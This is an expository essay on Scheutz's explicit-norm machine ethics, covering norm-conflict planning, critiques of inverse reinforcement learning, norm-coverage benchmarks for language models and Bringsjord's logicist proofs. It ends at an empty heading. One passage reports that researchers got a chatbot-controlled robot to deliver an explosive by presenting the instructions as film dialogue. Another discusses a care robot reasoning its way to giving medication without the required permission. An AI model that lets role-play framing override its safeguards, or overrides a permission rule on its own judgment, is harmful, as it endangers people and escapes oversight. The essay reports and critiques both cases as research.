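# Influence and criticism of Matthias Scheutz's explicit-norm approach to machine ethics

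## What Scheutz proposes and how a robot weighs its norms

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that act acceptably by moral standards. Researchers disagree over whether such a machine needs moral rules it can reason about, or whether good habits from its designers or training are enough. Matthias Scheutz, a professor of computer and cognitive science at Tufts University, takes the first view. He directs the university's Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory and, according to the lab's *Our Team* page, holds two doctorates, one in philosophy and one in cognitive science and computer science. He proposes that a robot should store social and moral norms as statements, so that it can follow them, cite them when asked for a reason, and change them when corrected.

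*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do, or not to do, action A in context C, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand it of one another. This demand separates a norm from a widespread habit. Queuing for coffee is a norm because people insist that others do it, whereas putting milk in coffee is only a habit, even though many people do it. Demands also vary in strength, from "suggested" to "required" and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and a robot can use these differences to choose between two norms when it cannot obey both.

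Scheutz has in mind what the philosopher James Moor calls an explicit ethical agent. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) distinguishes this from an implicit ethical agent, a machine whose designers have built safety into it, such as a cockpit alarm that sounds when the ground is near or a cash machine that checks the account before paying out. An explicit ethical agent has general principles, interprets them to fit the situation, and can work out a reasonable answer when they conflict. Moor leaves open how the machine would acquire its ethics, and allows that it might do so through neural network training. Scheutz is stricter about the form and wants norms that a person can teach the robot, and the robot can repeat back, in a sentence.

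### Why built-in safety is not enough

Scheutz starts from the observation that the world is "open", meaning that things happen that no designer thought of. In one example from *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, a cat jumps onto a stopped robot vacuum cleaner, the machine starts up, and the frightened cat leaps off and sprains its ankle. In another, a warehouse robot stops abruptly because its obstacle avoidance has detected a worker, and the worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it. Both machines are implicit ethical agents with working precautions, but neither can detect that it has done harm, so neither can learn from it.

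These cases show that designers miss things, but they show less clearly that stored norms would help, since a robot with an explicit rule against hurting animals would still have had to predict what the cat would do. Scheutz has a better argument about patching an ordinary decision procedure. If the designer adds a list of forbidden actions, the robot may do nothing, which can also be wrong. If the designer then forbids inaction where it is wrong, the robot will eventually meet a situation in which every option is forbidden and the rule gives no answer. The robot could fall back on the action with the highest utility (a numerical score for how good the outcome is), but this only helps if the score reflects how morally serious each action is. Once moral considerations are part of the score, the energy needed to carry a badly wounded person to hospital might decide whether the robot does so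 or merely calls for help and waits, and energy use should not decide that. Scheutz adds, citing Ronald Dworkin's dictum that rights trump utility, that some principles should not enter the calculation at all.

Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), describe a robot that looks after a largely immobile patient at home. The patient wakes in severe pain and wants medication. The robot has a duty to keep pain low and a duty to get a remote supervisor's permission before giving any drug, but the wireless connection is down. A human carer might give the drug and justify it afterwards. People use such reasons both to decide what to do and to avoid or reduce blame later. A robot with no representation of the rule it broke could not give the supervisor a reason for breaking it.

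Scheutz and Malle sketch how the robot might justify acting without permission. If "ought" implies "can", the robot has no duty to get permission when it cannot do so. It drops that duty, then drops the ban on acting without permission, and records its reasoning for later. The second step is doubtful because, even if the robot is excused from asking when it cannot reach a supervisor, the ban on giving drugs without permission may exist precisely for such moments. Still, somebody reading the record could find the doubtful step and object to it, which is much of what Scheutz wants from explicit norms.

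The general problem is more commonly called value alignment, the effort to make a system's behaviour fit what people want or value. Much of that work relies on learning methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In 2024 Scheutz said, in Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, that the proper term would be "norm alignment", because "machines really don't have any values". This reason is weak, since the term refers to people's values. His better reason is that norms are less a matter of individual assessment than a social regulatory mechanism. He gave the example of opening an umbrella over his head in a meeting, which would break a norm without offending anyone's values. He doesn't think anyone could write down all such norms, and he advised starting with the law and large principles (don't kill, don't steal, be polite)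 and letting the robot learn local norms from there.

### What a morally competent robot would need

Storing norms is only the first part of the programme. Bertram Malle, of Brown University, and Scheutz set out five elements of moral competence in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*:

- a system of norms, which the context activates and which the robot keeps up to date;
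- a moral vocabulary, with words for norms, for violations and for responses such as blaming, excusing and forgiving;
- moral judgment, or in their terms "cognition and affect", which covers noticing a violation and working out how far someone is to blame;
- moral decision and action, which they regard as ordinary decision-making under the guidance and constraint of norms;
- moral communication, such as explaining one's own conduct or criticising someone else's.

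To judge blame, a robot needs some grasp of intention as well as rules to match acts against. About three quarters of people think that someone who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying did so intentionally, but the case looks different if they learn that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room. The robot's tone matters too. If it says coldly that a man deserves blame for hitting a child, it may upset the listener even if the verdict is right.

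Malle and Scheutz predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if it seems to have norms and at least one of the other four elements. Their framework describes what people expect of one another, and they acknowledge that it does not settle what "true" moral competence is. A robot could therefore meet the standard in a community whose norms are bad.

Scheutz's laboratory builds these capacities into DIARC, a robot control architecture that links perception, language, reasoning and action. The first additions, which Scheutz and Malle describe, went into its Action Manager, the component that carries out scripts of actions. Each script has a set of impermissible actions. If the next action is impermissible, the Action Manager searches for a permissible substitute. If it finds none, it uses a moral reasoner, where the robot has one, to determine whether leaving the action undone would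 be worse. Depending on the result, it performs the action anyway or lets the script fail, and it stores a trace of the alternatives and overrides. A second addition was a set of impermissible states, because it is far easier to forbid a patient's dehydration than to list every action that could cause it. However, the robot must then work out whether a goal implies a forbidden state, and Scheutz and Malle had no settled way to stop such reasoning from continuing indefinitely.

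Three years later, Scheutz (2017) wrote in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* that no cognitive architecture yet had even rudimentary moral competence. As the override step in DIARC shows, one thing missing was a specification of how the moral reasoner decides which norm gives way.

### Pricing a broken norm

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2018), Daniel Kasenberg, working in the Tufts laboratory, and Scheutz proposed a way to resolve conflicts between norms. Their method combines two existing formalisms. One is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model that consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to the next. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in an MDP. Most MDPs also have a reward function, but this method does not use one. Instead, each state has a label that lists the facts true in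 it, such as that the rooms are clean.

The other formalism is linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about time. Its operators are G ("at every future step"), F ("at some future step"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). The duty to keep the house clean becomes *G roomsClean*. "Don't talk to people while they are speaking" becomes a formula requiring, for every person, that the robot not talk until that person has stopped speaking.

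A norm in this system is a pair ⟨w, φ⟩, where φ is an LTL formula and w is a positive number for its importance. A standard program turns each formula into an automaton, an abstract machine that reads the facts at each step and moves between states to track the norm's status. These are deterministic Rabin automata, which accept or reject an infinite history according to which of their states keep recurring. The planner then combines all the automata with the MDP. Each state of the combined model specifies the condition of the world and the current state of every automaton, so a policy can depend on past events as well as current facts.

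If all the norms were compatible, the planner could look for the policy most likely to satisfy every one of them. When they conflict outright that probability is zero whatever the robot does, and all policies tie. Kasenberg and Scheutz break the tie by letting the robot suspend norms for a price. At each step it chooses a physical action and also, for each norm, "keep" or "suspend". A kept norm costs nothing and its automaton moves as usual. A suspended norm costs w, and its automaton stays where it was, as though the step had not occurred. The violation cost of a whole course of events is the discounted total:

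violation cost = sum over all steps t of γ^t × (total weight of the norms suspended at t)

Here γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later suspensions count for less. The planner uses value iteration, a standard procedure that repeatedly updates each state's estimated violation cost from those of the states that can follow it, until the estimates settle. It then selects the policy with the lowest expected violation cost among those that lead to a part of the model where the robot can keep satisfying its automata indefinitely.

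The planner does all this once, before the robot moves. During operation, the robot recalculates after every step which past suspensions would explain its history with the lowest total penalty, so an unlucky outcome does not leave it with an outdated account of its norms' status. The method also avoids "normative explosion", the result in standard logics of obligation that two incompatible duties make everything obligatory, because it assigns a penalty to the conflict instead of drawing inferences from it.

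### The vacuum robot

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the planner on a simulated vacuum cleaner in a two-room house. The robot has a limited battery, which it can recharge at a dock, and a limited stock of "health", which it cannot restore. A simulated person changes rooms with probability 0.125 at each step and, in most of the scenarios, makes a new mess with probability 0.2. The discount factor is 0.99, so suspending a norm forever carries a total penalty of w/(1 − 0.99), or 100 times the norm's weight, as the last column of the table shows.

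| Norm | Weight | Cost if suspended for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 | 100 |
| Do not interrupt people who are talking | 5 | 500 |
| Do not be damaged | 200 | 20,000 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |

A robot with only the cleaning norm cannot obey it perfectly, because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. The robot vacuums for as long as it can and then docks. It suspends the norm for a while to avoid draining its battery and having to suspend the norm permanently.

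In the next example, vacuuming a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle dries up by itself in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, or about 2.97, and the penalty for damage is 200, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot goes and cleans that.

Broken glass does not dry up, and it injures the person each time they walk into the room. Leaving it for a single step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. Vacuuming it carries a penalty of 200 for damage, so the robot vacuums the glass.

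In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone in the other room. Reaching the person takes one step, and the probability that the call is still going on is 0.8, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. After the warning, the person can step around the glass safely, and the robot leaves it on the floor permanently, which adds a penalty of 100. The total of 103.96 is below the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call.

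Kasenberg and Scheutz count all four outcomes as reasonable. The first three are hard to fault. The fourth is odder, because a household might well expect its vacuum cleaner to deal with the glass after giving the warning. It also depends on the discount factor, even though changing that factor changes nothing of moral interest in the situation. At 0.995 instead of 0.99, the penalty for a permanently dirty room is 200, the warning option comes to 203.98, and the robot would vacuum the glass after all.

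Adding up weights has other consequences that the scenarios do not show. One instance of damage to the robot is forty times as bad as one interruption, yet endless interruption (500) outweighs one instance of damage (200). Many people would accept that, since small wrongs can add up. The treatment of risk to people is more troubling. An injury that is certain (40,000) outweighs suspending all three other norms for ever (20,600). But if the chance of injury is below 0.5 per cent (200/40,000), then by its own weights the robot should let the person run the risk rather than accept damage to itself. Scheutz had ruled out this kind of exchange when he cited Dworkin.

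A strict ranking of norms would prevent the exchange, and Kasenberg and Scheutz name such a ranking as an option for later work. But if injury ranks absolutely above damage, even a one-in-a-billion chance of injury outweighs the certain destruction of the robot. A robot that can never rule out such chances may do very little cleaning, whereas weights allow it to act.

The paper calls it "debatable" whether discounting is valid for the wrongness of future violations. At a discount factor of 0.99, an injury 69 steps away counts about half as much as one now, and it is hard to see why it should. The discount is there because without it, any norm suspended forever would carry an infinite penalty, and the planner could not compare one such policy with another. The alternatives the paper considers are no better. Planning over a fixed number of steps is similarly short-sighted, and if the planner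 minimises the average penalty per step, a temporary violation adds nothing to that average, however serious it is.

This work was a proof of concept, run in simulation with at most four norms. The robot had a complete and correct model of how its world behaves, and the relevant facts about each state were already labelled, so it never had to recognise an injury or a phone call through a camera. The computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. The robot also could not yet explain itself, although a record of which norm it suspended and when is most of what an explanation would need. Kasenberg and Scheutz list a mechanism for justifying its behaviour as future work. They wrote the formulas and chose the weights themselves, but suggest that a robot might instead learn its norms from spoken instruction or from watching how others behave.

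## Stated norms against learned values, and the problem of coverage

A robot in a real household would need far more norms than the vacuum robot's four. Supporters of the main rival to Scheutz's approach doubt that anyone could write them all down, and propose that machines learn what people value from how they behave.

### The case for learning

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a machine can follow its instructions exactly and still behave badly. A vacuum cleaner that aims to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. Even when engineers can prove that a machine meets its specification, they can't prove that the specification is what people want, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

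The problem gets worse as the machine's range of activity widens. Using law as their example, Russell and his co-authors argue that present methods are far from able to render a whole body of law literally, and that a literal rendering would work badly anyway, because legislators expect their words to be interpreted case by case by people with shared background values, which a machine might lack. They suggest that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) "may offer a viable approach".

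An ordinary planner is given a reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers one from behaviour. It takes a Markov decision process without a reward function, plus records of how someone acted in it, and looks for a reward function under which those actions would be close to optimal. The robot then plans with this function, without anyone having to state a value. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, add that learning can pick up preferences that people hold but cannot formalise, and can adapt as a society's morality changes. They cite a related method, in which people rank a language model's outputs, that has made such models less toxic without anyone defining toxicity for every possible wording.

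Classical inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the person acts optimally and without regard to the robot. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) replaces this with a game in which person and robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person initially knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn actively. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor and relaxes the assumption that the person is rational. An objection to learning by passive observation therefore does not rule out learned values in general.

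### What behaviour leaves out

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, reply that people judge one another by intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals (what someone would have done had things been different) as well as by behaviour. Opening a fire hydrant looks the same whether the person wants to put out a fire or cool down children in a heatwave, and in a drought water restrictions may count against it. Conversely, calling a nurse and rushing over to hold a patient's hand look different, but both may follow the norm of attending to someone in pain.

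Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, but a reward function doesn't capture why an agent values something. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values being free of flu. A utility function can record that she values both, but not that she values one because of the other. Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, make a similar complaint about agents trained by reward, whose only justification for a decision is that "it maximized the reward". This is the strongest part of the reply, because more observations would not enable a reward function to represent these reasons.

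The charge that bad examples teach bad conduct is less specific to IRL. Arnold and his co-authors imagine a learner in a shop with a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the learner, who loses 100 if caught stealing. Buying gains the learner 30, and stealing gains it, on average, 60 minus 100 times the chance of being caught, so stealing pays better whenever that chance is below 30 per cent. A robot that learns from people who shoplift for this reason will learn to do the same. The paper concedes that any learning by observation has this problem, and a robot that inferred norms from thieves would infer bad norms. Its owner could at least read the norm and delete it, whereas a reward function is hard to correct by talking to the robot.

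### A robot that cannot remember

Their technical argument is about time. Standard IRL makes the Markov assumption that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Any such reward function has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

Suppose there are three states, A, B and C. From A or C the robot can only go to B, and from B it can go to either A or C. One norm requires a robot that reaches B from A to continue to C, and another requires a robot that reaches B from C to go back to A. A robot that follows both norms therefore travels A, B, C, B, A, B, C and so on. In B, the right move depends on the robot's previous state, which the current state does not include.

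Arnold and colleagues conclude that any policy based only on the current state fails half the time. Half is in fact the lowest failure rate such a policy can achieve when it runs on its own. A robot that always goes from B to C moves back and forth between them and breaks a norm on every visit to B after the first, while one that always goes from B to A breaks a norm on every visit. If the robot goes from B to C with probability x, then in the long run it has also come from C with probability x, so its failure rate is x² + (1 − x)². This is lowest at x = 0.5, where it equals one half.

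In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) applied the argument to a care robot. A sick person occasionally signals that they want care or that they no longer want it, and the robot should give care only if the most recent signal was consent. At each step of the simulation, either signal arrives with probability 0.1, so most steps have no signal. The state records whether consent has just arrived, whether the person has just withdrawn it, and whether the robot gave care at the previous step.

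They ran 500 trials. In each, a planner that already had the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps, a standard IRL program inferred a reward function from them, and the resulting policy ran for another 30 episodes of 30 steps. In every trial, this policy either gave care without consent or withheld care that the person wanted in 30 to 70 per cent of time steps, compared with about 50 per cent for a robot choosing at random.

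Kasenberg and colleagues accept that the designers could have prevented the failure by including the last signal in the state. But they argue that designers cannot know beforehand which parts of the past will matter, since knowing what an unfamiliar norm depends on is nearly the same as knowing the norm. Storing the whole history would not help, because the robot would never be in the same state twice and could not generalise. The researchers allow that a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, could perhaps learn what to remember while it learns the reward, but they doubt that anyone could interpret the result well enough for ethical use.

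That answer is good, but the experiment supports it less well than the three-state example does. The state already records the robot's previous action, which is all the memory the task requires. A robot that looks only at the current state will never break the norm if it obeys each signal when it comes and otherwise repeats its last action. A reward function that scored actions as well as states could produce this policy, but the IRL program in the trials had one feature for each of the six states and none for actions. Since the robot's action has the same effect on the next state whatever the current state, rewards on states alone make the same action best in every state. The best policy is therefore always to give care or never to give it, and either would be wrong about half the time, which fits the reported range.

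The objection about memory is also weaker against the learned systems now in use. A large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language, works from the preceding conversation, so it has access to any withdrawal of consent made earlier in that conversation. But Scheutz's side has the stronger case on whether anyone can inspect and correct what such a model has learned.

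### Inferring the norm instead of the reward

Scheutz's laboratory also has its own method of learning from behaviour, norm inference, which takes the same kind of observations as IRL but returns a logical formula. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a program that searches for formulas in linear temporal logic by keeping and recombining the better ones over 50 generations. A good formula is short, and the demonstrator comes much closer to satisfying it than an agent acting at random would. Without this comparison, a formula that any behaviour satisfies would look like a perfect explanation. The program scores violations with a discounted cost like the one in the norm-conflict planner.

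In one test, the demonstrator kept trying to reach a good state but had only a 0.01 probability of success per attempt. When the program scored formulas by what happened, it found the right one, "always good", in 2 of 20 runs, and in most runs it returned a formula that nothing could satisfy. When it scored them by the actions the demonstrator chose, it found the right one in all 20. This partly undercuts the claim that behaviour does not reveal intentions, because behaviour can reveal them if the learner knows how likely the demonstrator's actions were to succeed.

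The other test used a cleaning robot in a model with 77 states. The demonstrator followed a formula of five symbols, but the search never returned it as a best answer, because shorter formulas such as "the room is always clean" led to the same behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that the shorter formula arguably describes the behaviour better. That is fair, but one set of observations can then fit several norms, which might require different behaviour in a new situation. The slower version of the search took about nine hours. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the approach "certainly intractable" for much larger problems, and expect IRL would have converged faster in both tests.

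By the same count, the consent norm has fifteen symbols, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz say that norm inference could find this norm "in principle" but would take a long time, and they report no run in which it did. They tested it instead on a four-by-four grid with random rewards, where an agent following the inferred norms often earned nearly as much as the demonstrator. They therefore showed that IRL fails on the consent norm, but not that norm inference succeeds. Norm inference also needs someone to supply the facts from which it builds formulas, much as IRL usually needs someone to supply features.

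### Which norms the robot has, and when they apply

Coverage is the share of a setting's relevant norms that the robot both has and can recognise as applying. Tennant and colleagues think it is extremely hard, if not impossible, to write rules for every unsafe or unethical situation. A rule against harm is of little use unless the robot can tell what counts as harm in a kitchen, a hospital or a conversation.

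Scheutz and his co-authors do not dispute this. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz call purely hand-coded morality intractable and propose a hybrid, in which stated norms limit what a reward-driven learner may do. In their small grid example, a norm forbids the goal that is easier to reach, and the learner goes to the permitted one. Scheutz later advised beginning with law and broad principles and then learning local norms, which follows the same plan. This answers the objection only if robots can learn them.

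When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95 per cent of the norms belonged to only one scene. A robot that has learned how to behave in a library has therefore learned little about how to behave on a jogging path. It must also work out which scene it is in from the room, the time, the event, and the roles of everyone present, including its own. Malle and colleagues describe four kinds of evidence the robot could learn from, but each has gaps.

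| Evidence | What it can reveal | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | The norm, and often how strongly people demand it | People seldom give it, and it leaves the context and the action underspecified |
| Patterns of behaviour | How common a practice is | People who obey a prohibition usually do nothing visible, and a common practice may only be a common desire |
| Consequences | A cost to the person acting, or a benefit to others, suggests a norm | The robot must work out people's goals and what they gave up |
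| Approval and disapproval | A rebuke reveals a prohibition and its strength | People rarely praise ordinary compliance, and rebukes are rare where most people obey |

On a hot beach, for instance, many people queue for ice cream and eat it, but only the queuing follows a norm. In a classroom, a robot using plain inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) might conclude that the teacher is breaking the rules, because the teacher does not behave like the students.

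Malle, Bello and Scheutz conclude that observation alone will not produce a norm-competent robot. They want the robot to start with a set of legal, moral and social norms and extend it by using all four kinds of evidence and asking for advice. If a goal matches none of the robot's duties in the current context, the robot could say so and ask. They also suggest restricting the robot to a place with few contexts, such as a nursing home or a cafeteria. This restriction is their most practical answer to the coverage objection, though it partly gives up the open world that Scheutz's argument started from.

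Their answer to bad teachers is weaker. They trust the community to make up for the failings of some of its members, as it does with children. In Scheutz's laboratory, according to Tufts Now, a robot accepts new facts only from people with the right level of trust. That would stop a prankster but would not help if the trusted people, or the whole community, held a bad norm.

### Can language models fill the gap?

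A model trained on much of what people have written might already have learned the local norms. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scheutz's laboratory and the US Army Research Laboratory, tested this with a set of scenes called SNIC (Situated Norms in Context). Each scene contains an ambiguous request. For example, someone who asks for "the mug" presumably wants the clean one when serving drinks and the dirty one when washing up.

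The researchers wrote 120 scenes and showed them to 210 people. They kept the 51 in which the object that fitted the intended norm got or tied for the most votes, and generated 9,000 variants by changing details such as the objects and the room. Twelve LLMs then chose an object in each variant. Given a description of the scene and a formal-logic version of it, they averaged about 44 per cent. When the prompt also listed the norms, the average rose to 70.5 per cent. GPT-4.1, the best model, went from 59.6 to 99.6 per cent, while a small Llama model reached only 26.6 per cent even with the list.

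This is good evidence that a capable model can apply stated norms, but weaker evidence that stating norms solves the coverage problem, because the list contained the same norms the researchers had used to derive the right answers. The list had seven norms and two rules for conflicts between them, and nobody has such a list for a real house.

The low scores without the list also do not show that the models lack knowledge that people have. In the 51 scenes the researchers kept, people chose only the norm-guided object in about half of their 460 responses, and chose it along with other objects in roughly another third. Agreement between people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from −0.113 to 0.215 across the nine groups of scenes. People could select several objects, so their results are not directly comparable with the models' scores. Still, when people agree this little,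 a model's choice of another object may just reflect a different reading of an ambiguous request.

The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, but a related test has since included newer ones. In *NORA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models short first-person videos and asked them to propose next actions and justify them with visible facts and reasons. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 0.385. The score measures agreement with human-reviewed answers and is not a percentage of competence. The models often named a plausible action and noticed relevant facts, but had trouble listing the full range of reasonable actions and linking each to the right reasons. Here too, the reference answers are only one standard. When three people each proposed an action for 30 of the clips, their average agreement with the reference actions was 0.257, below the 0.370 that GPT-5.2 scored on the full set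 when asked only for an action. Li and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled comparison, and it gives no reason to think people are worse at choosing what to do.

### Written principles and learned interpreters

AI companies now combine the two approaches. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) sets out principles used to train its Claude models. It replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why the model should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that more capable models need judgment in cases their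 instructions don't cover. The new version keeps firm boundaries but drops much of the detailed style guidance. Like Scheutz's starting package, both documents put broad principles first. They leave a learned model to apply those principles, and the model supplies the flexible interpretation that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark found missing from a literal code of law.

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue in *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026) that robots run by such models need safeguards that take account of context, because pouring hot water into a mug is harmless but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. One of their proposals, as GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes it, is an "AI constitution" of explicit rules in the robot's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. They do not rely on it alone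 because, as the same article reports, researchers once got a chatbot-controlled robot to deliver an explosive device by presenting the instructions to the chatbot as film dialogue.

In DIARC, by contrast, the Action Manager checks each action against a stored list of forbidden ones, and calling the order a film script does not change the list. The check still fails if the robot doesn't recognise that the parcel is a bomb, so explicit norms need good perception and interpretation as much as constitutions do. But if the robot takes a harmful action, an engineer can look up whether the norm was missing or the robot failed to apply it. When a learned model interprets a principle, determines whether it applies and selects the action, an engineer can read the principle but may not be able to trace how it led to the action. Robey and his co-authors also want safety checks at several stages of the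 robot's control system, and training data that helps the model distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

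## Bringsjord's proofs, and the cost of reasoning with many norms

A robot with the right norms still needs a way to choose actions based on them. Scheutz's planner looks for the policy with the lowest violation cost. Selmer Bringsjord, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) who works in formal logic, agrees that norms should be explicit, but he wants the robot to prove that an action is permissible before performing it.

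### A shared project

Scheutz and Bringsjord worked together on Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots, a project that the US Office of Naval Research began funding in 2014. Scheutz led it, with Bringsjord and Malle as co-investigators. The Tufts HRI Lab also lists Georgetown and Yale as partners. Scheutz's laboratory was to supply the architecture, DIARC, and Bringsjord's was to supply logics for moral reasoning and programs that could reason in them. Malle's group at Brown contributed the psychology of moral norms and judgment.

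*Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) presents the laboratory's four-level design. The first level is a fast, shallow check, inspired by the software behind IBM's question-answering system Watson, that flags situations that may be ethically serious. The second looks for a similar past case and reuses the decision. If that gives no confident answer, the third searches for a proof in a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus. The fourth adds a richer treatment of "if", for statements about what would have happened had things been different. The system then passes its answer back to DIARC.

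In an example from Rensselaer, a robot medic is taking urgently needed medication to a field hospital when it comes across a Marine with a broken thigh bone. It must decide whether to stop, and then whether it may cause intense pain by applying traction that could prevent fatal bleeding. Bringsjord wants the deeper levels because, he argues, no finite set of rules written beforehand can cover every situation in a war. His answer to this coverage objection is that a robot can derive verdicts nobody wrote down. But it still needs principles and facts to derive them from.

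### The case for proof

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that robots perform only actions that they can prove permissible in a deontic logic that people have chosen. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, and the method uses it to express an ethical code precisely. The method does not favour any one moral theory, so a hospital could use utilitarian rules for doses of painkillers and strict duties for mercy killing.

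The best argument Bringsjord and his co-authors make for trusting proofs over trials is that a robot that has behaved well in a thousand trials may still misbehave in the next, whereas a valid proof holds in every situation where its premises are true. People can also check a proof, so they prefer natural deduction, which works by making suppositions and drawing consequences as a mathematician would. Few people can follow the method that many automated provers use. If the robot can't reach a verdict, it stops and human overseers decide.

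They illustrate the method with two robots in an intensive care unit. One could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and the other could delay a patient's expensive pain relief to save money. Of four candidate codes, only the one that forbids both actions lets them prove that the best outcome will occur. This result is modest because the researchers ranked the outcomes themselves and assumed that the robots always carry out their strictest obligations. The proof guarantees that the robots' conduct fits the code, but people still have to choose a good code, and the robots have to perceive the ward correctly.

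### What the calculus can express

The deontic cognitive event calculus builds on the event calculus, an existing formalism for describing how actions change facts, such as which track a trolley is on. It adds operators for what an agent perceives, knows, believes, desires, intends, says and ought to do. Each operator takes an agent and a time, so K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows at time t that φ. The obligation operator also takes a condition, so O(a, t, φ, χ) means that at time t, if φ holds, a ought to bring about χ.

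Since φ can itself be a statement about someone's mind, beliefs can nest. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017) describes a planner that can take "Jack believes that Jill believes there is one block on the table" as a goal. Nesting matters because people can be wrong. One rule of the calculus is that when a speaker tells a hearer something, the hearer comes to believe that the speaker believes it. If a patient tells a care robot that she has taken her pill, the robot can conclude that she thinks so and check the pillbox before acting on it. (The rule does assume that she is sincere.)

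Ordinary first-order logic, which deals with objects and their relations, can't handle knowledge by treating "knows" as one more relation. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) give the example of an agent who knows that the killer is the owner of the knife, but does not know that Moe is the killer. Moe owns the knife. First-order logic allows "the owner of the knife" to be replaced with "Moe", so it follows that the agent knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts the premise that the agent does not know this.

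Their theorem prover, ShadowProver, blocks the substitution by "shadowing". It replaces each statement about belief, knowledge or obligation with a single symbol that has no internal parts, then passes everything to a standard first-order prover (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, 2019). If that prover finds no proof, ShadowProver applies the special rules for beliefs and obligations, adds the results to the premises, and tries again.

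### The trolley case

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the calculus on the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about actions that do both good and harm. In their version, an action is permissible if it meets four conditions:

- it is not forbidden in itself;
- the good outweighs the harm by more than a set threshold;
- the agent intends some good effect and no bad one;
- the harm is not a means to the good.

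A runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one scenario, the robot can switch it to another track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, there is no switch, but the robot can stop the trolley by pushing the third person in front of it. The premises, 39 formulas in the first scenario and 38 in the second, describe where everyone is and how the trolley moves. Each death has a value of −1, and the threshold is 0.5. A further premise states that the robot ought to save the two people. In the calculus, this duty and the robot's belief that it has the duty together imply that the robot intends to save them.

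On the simplest count, either action prevents two deaths and causes one, a net gain of 1, which is above the threshold. Neither action is forbidden in itself, and the robot does not intend the third person's death. The actions differ on the fourth condition, which the program tests by deleting every premise that mentions the third person and checking whether the other two still survive. They survive if the robot throws the switch, because the trolley still changes track, but not if it pushes, because nothing stops the trolley. The robot may therefore throw the switch but may not push. Each simulation of events took 0.6 to 1.1 seconds, and checking the other conditions took about another second in total.

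The verdicts match what most people say about such cases, and anyone who disagrees can see which condition decided the verdict. But Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the test for means "far from perfect" and point out that it becomes unintuitive when the two effects involve the same object. They also leave out a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have had to act, because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

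A larger problem is that the first and third conditions depend partly on the absence of a proof. The program treats an action as not forbidden if it cannot prove a prohibition from the premises, so an action passes if the designers forgot to prohibit it. This assurance is weaker than the 2006 slogan suggests, and the method depends as much as Scheutz's does on its designers including every relevant norm.

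### Proof or least cost

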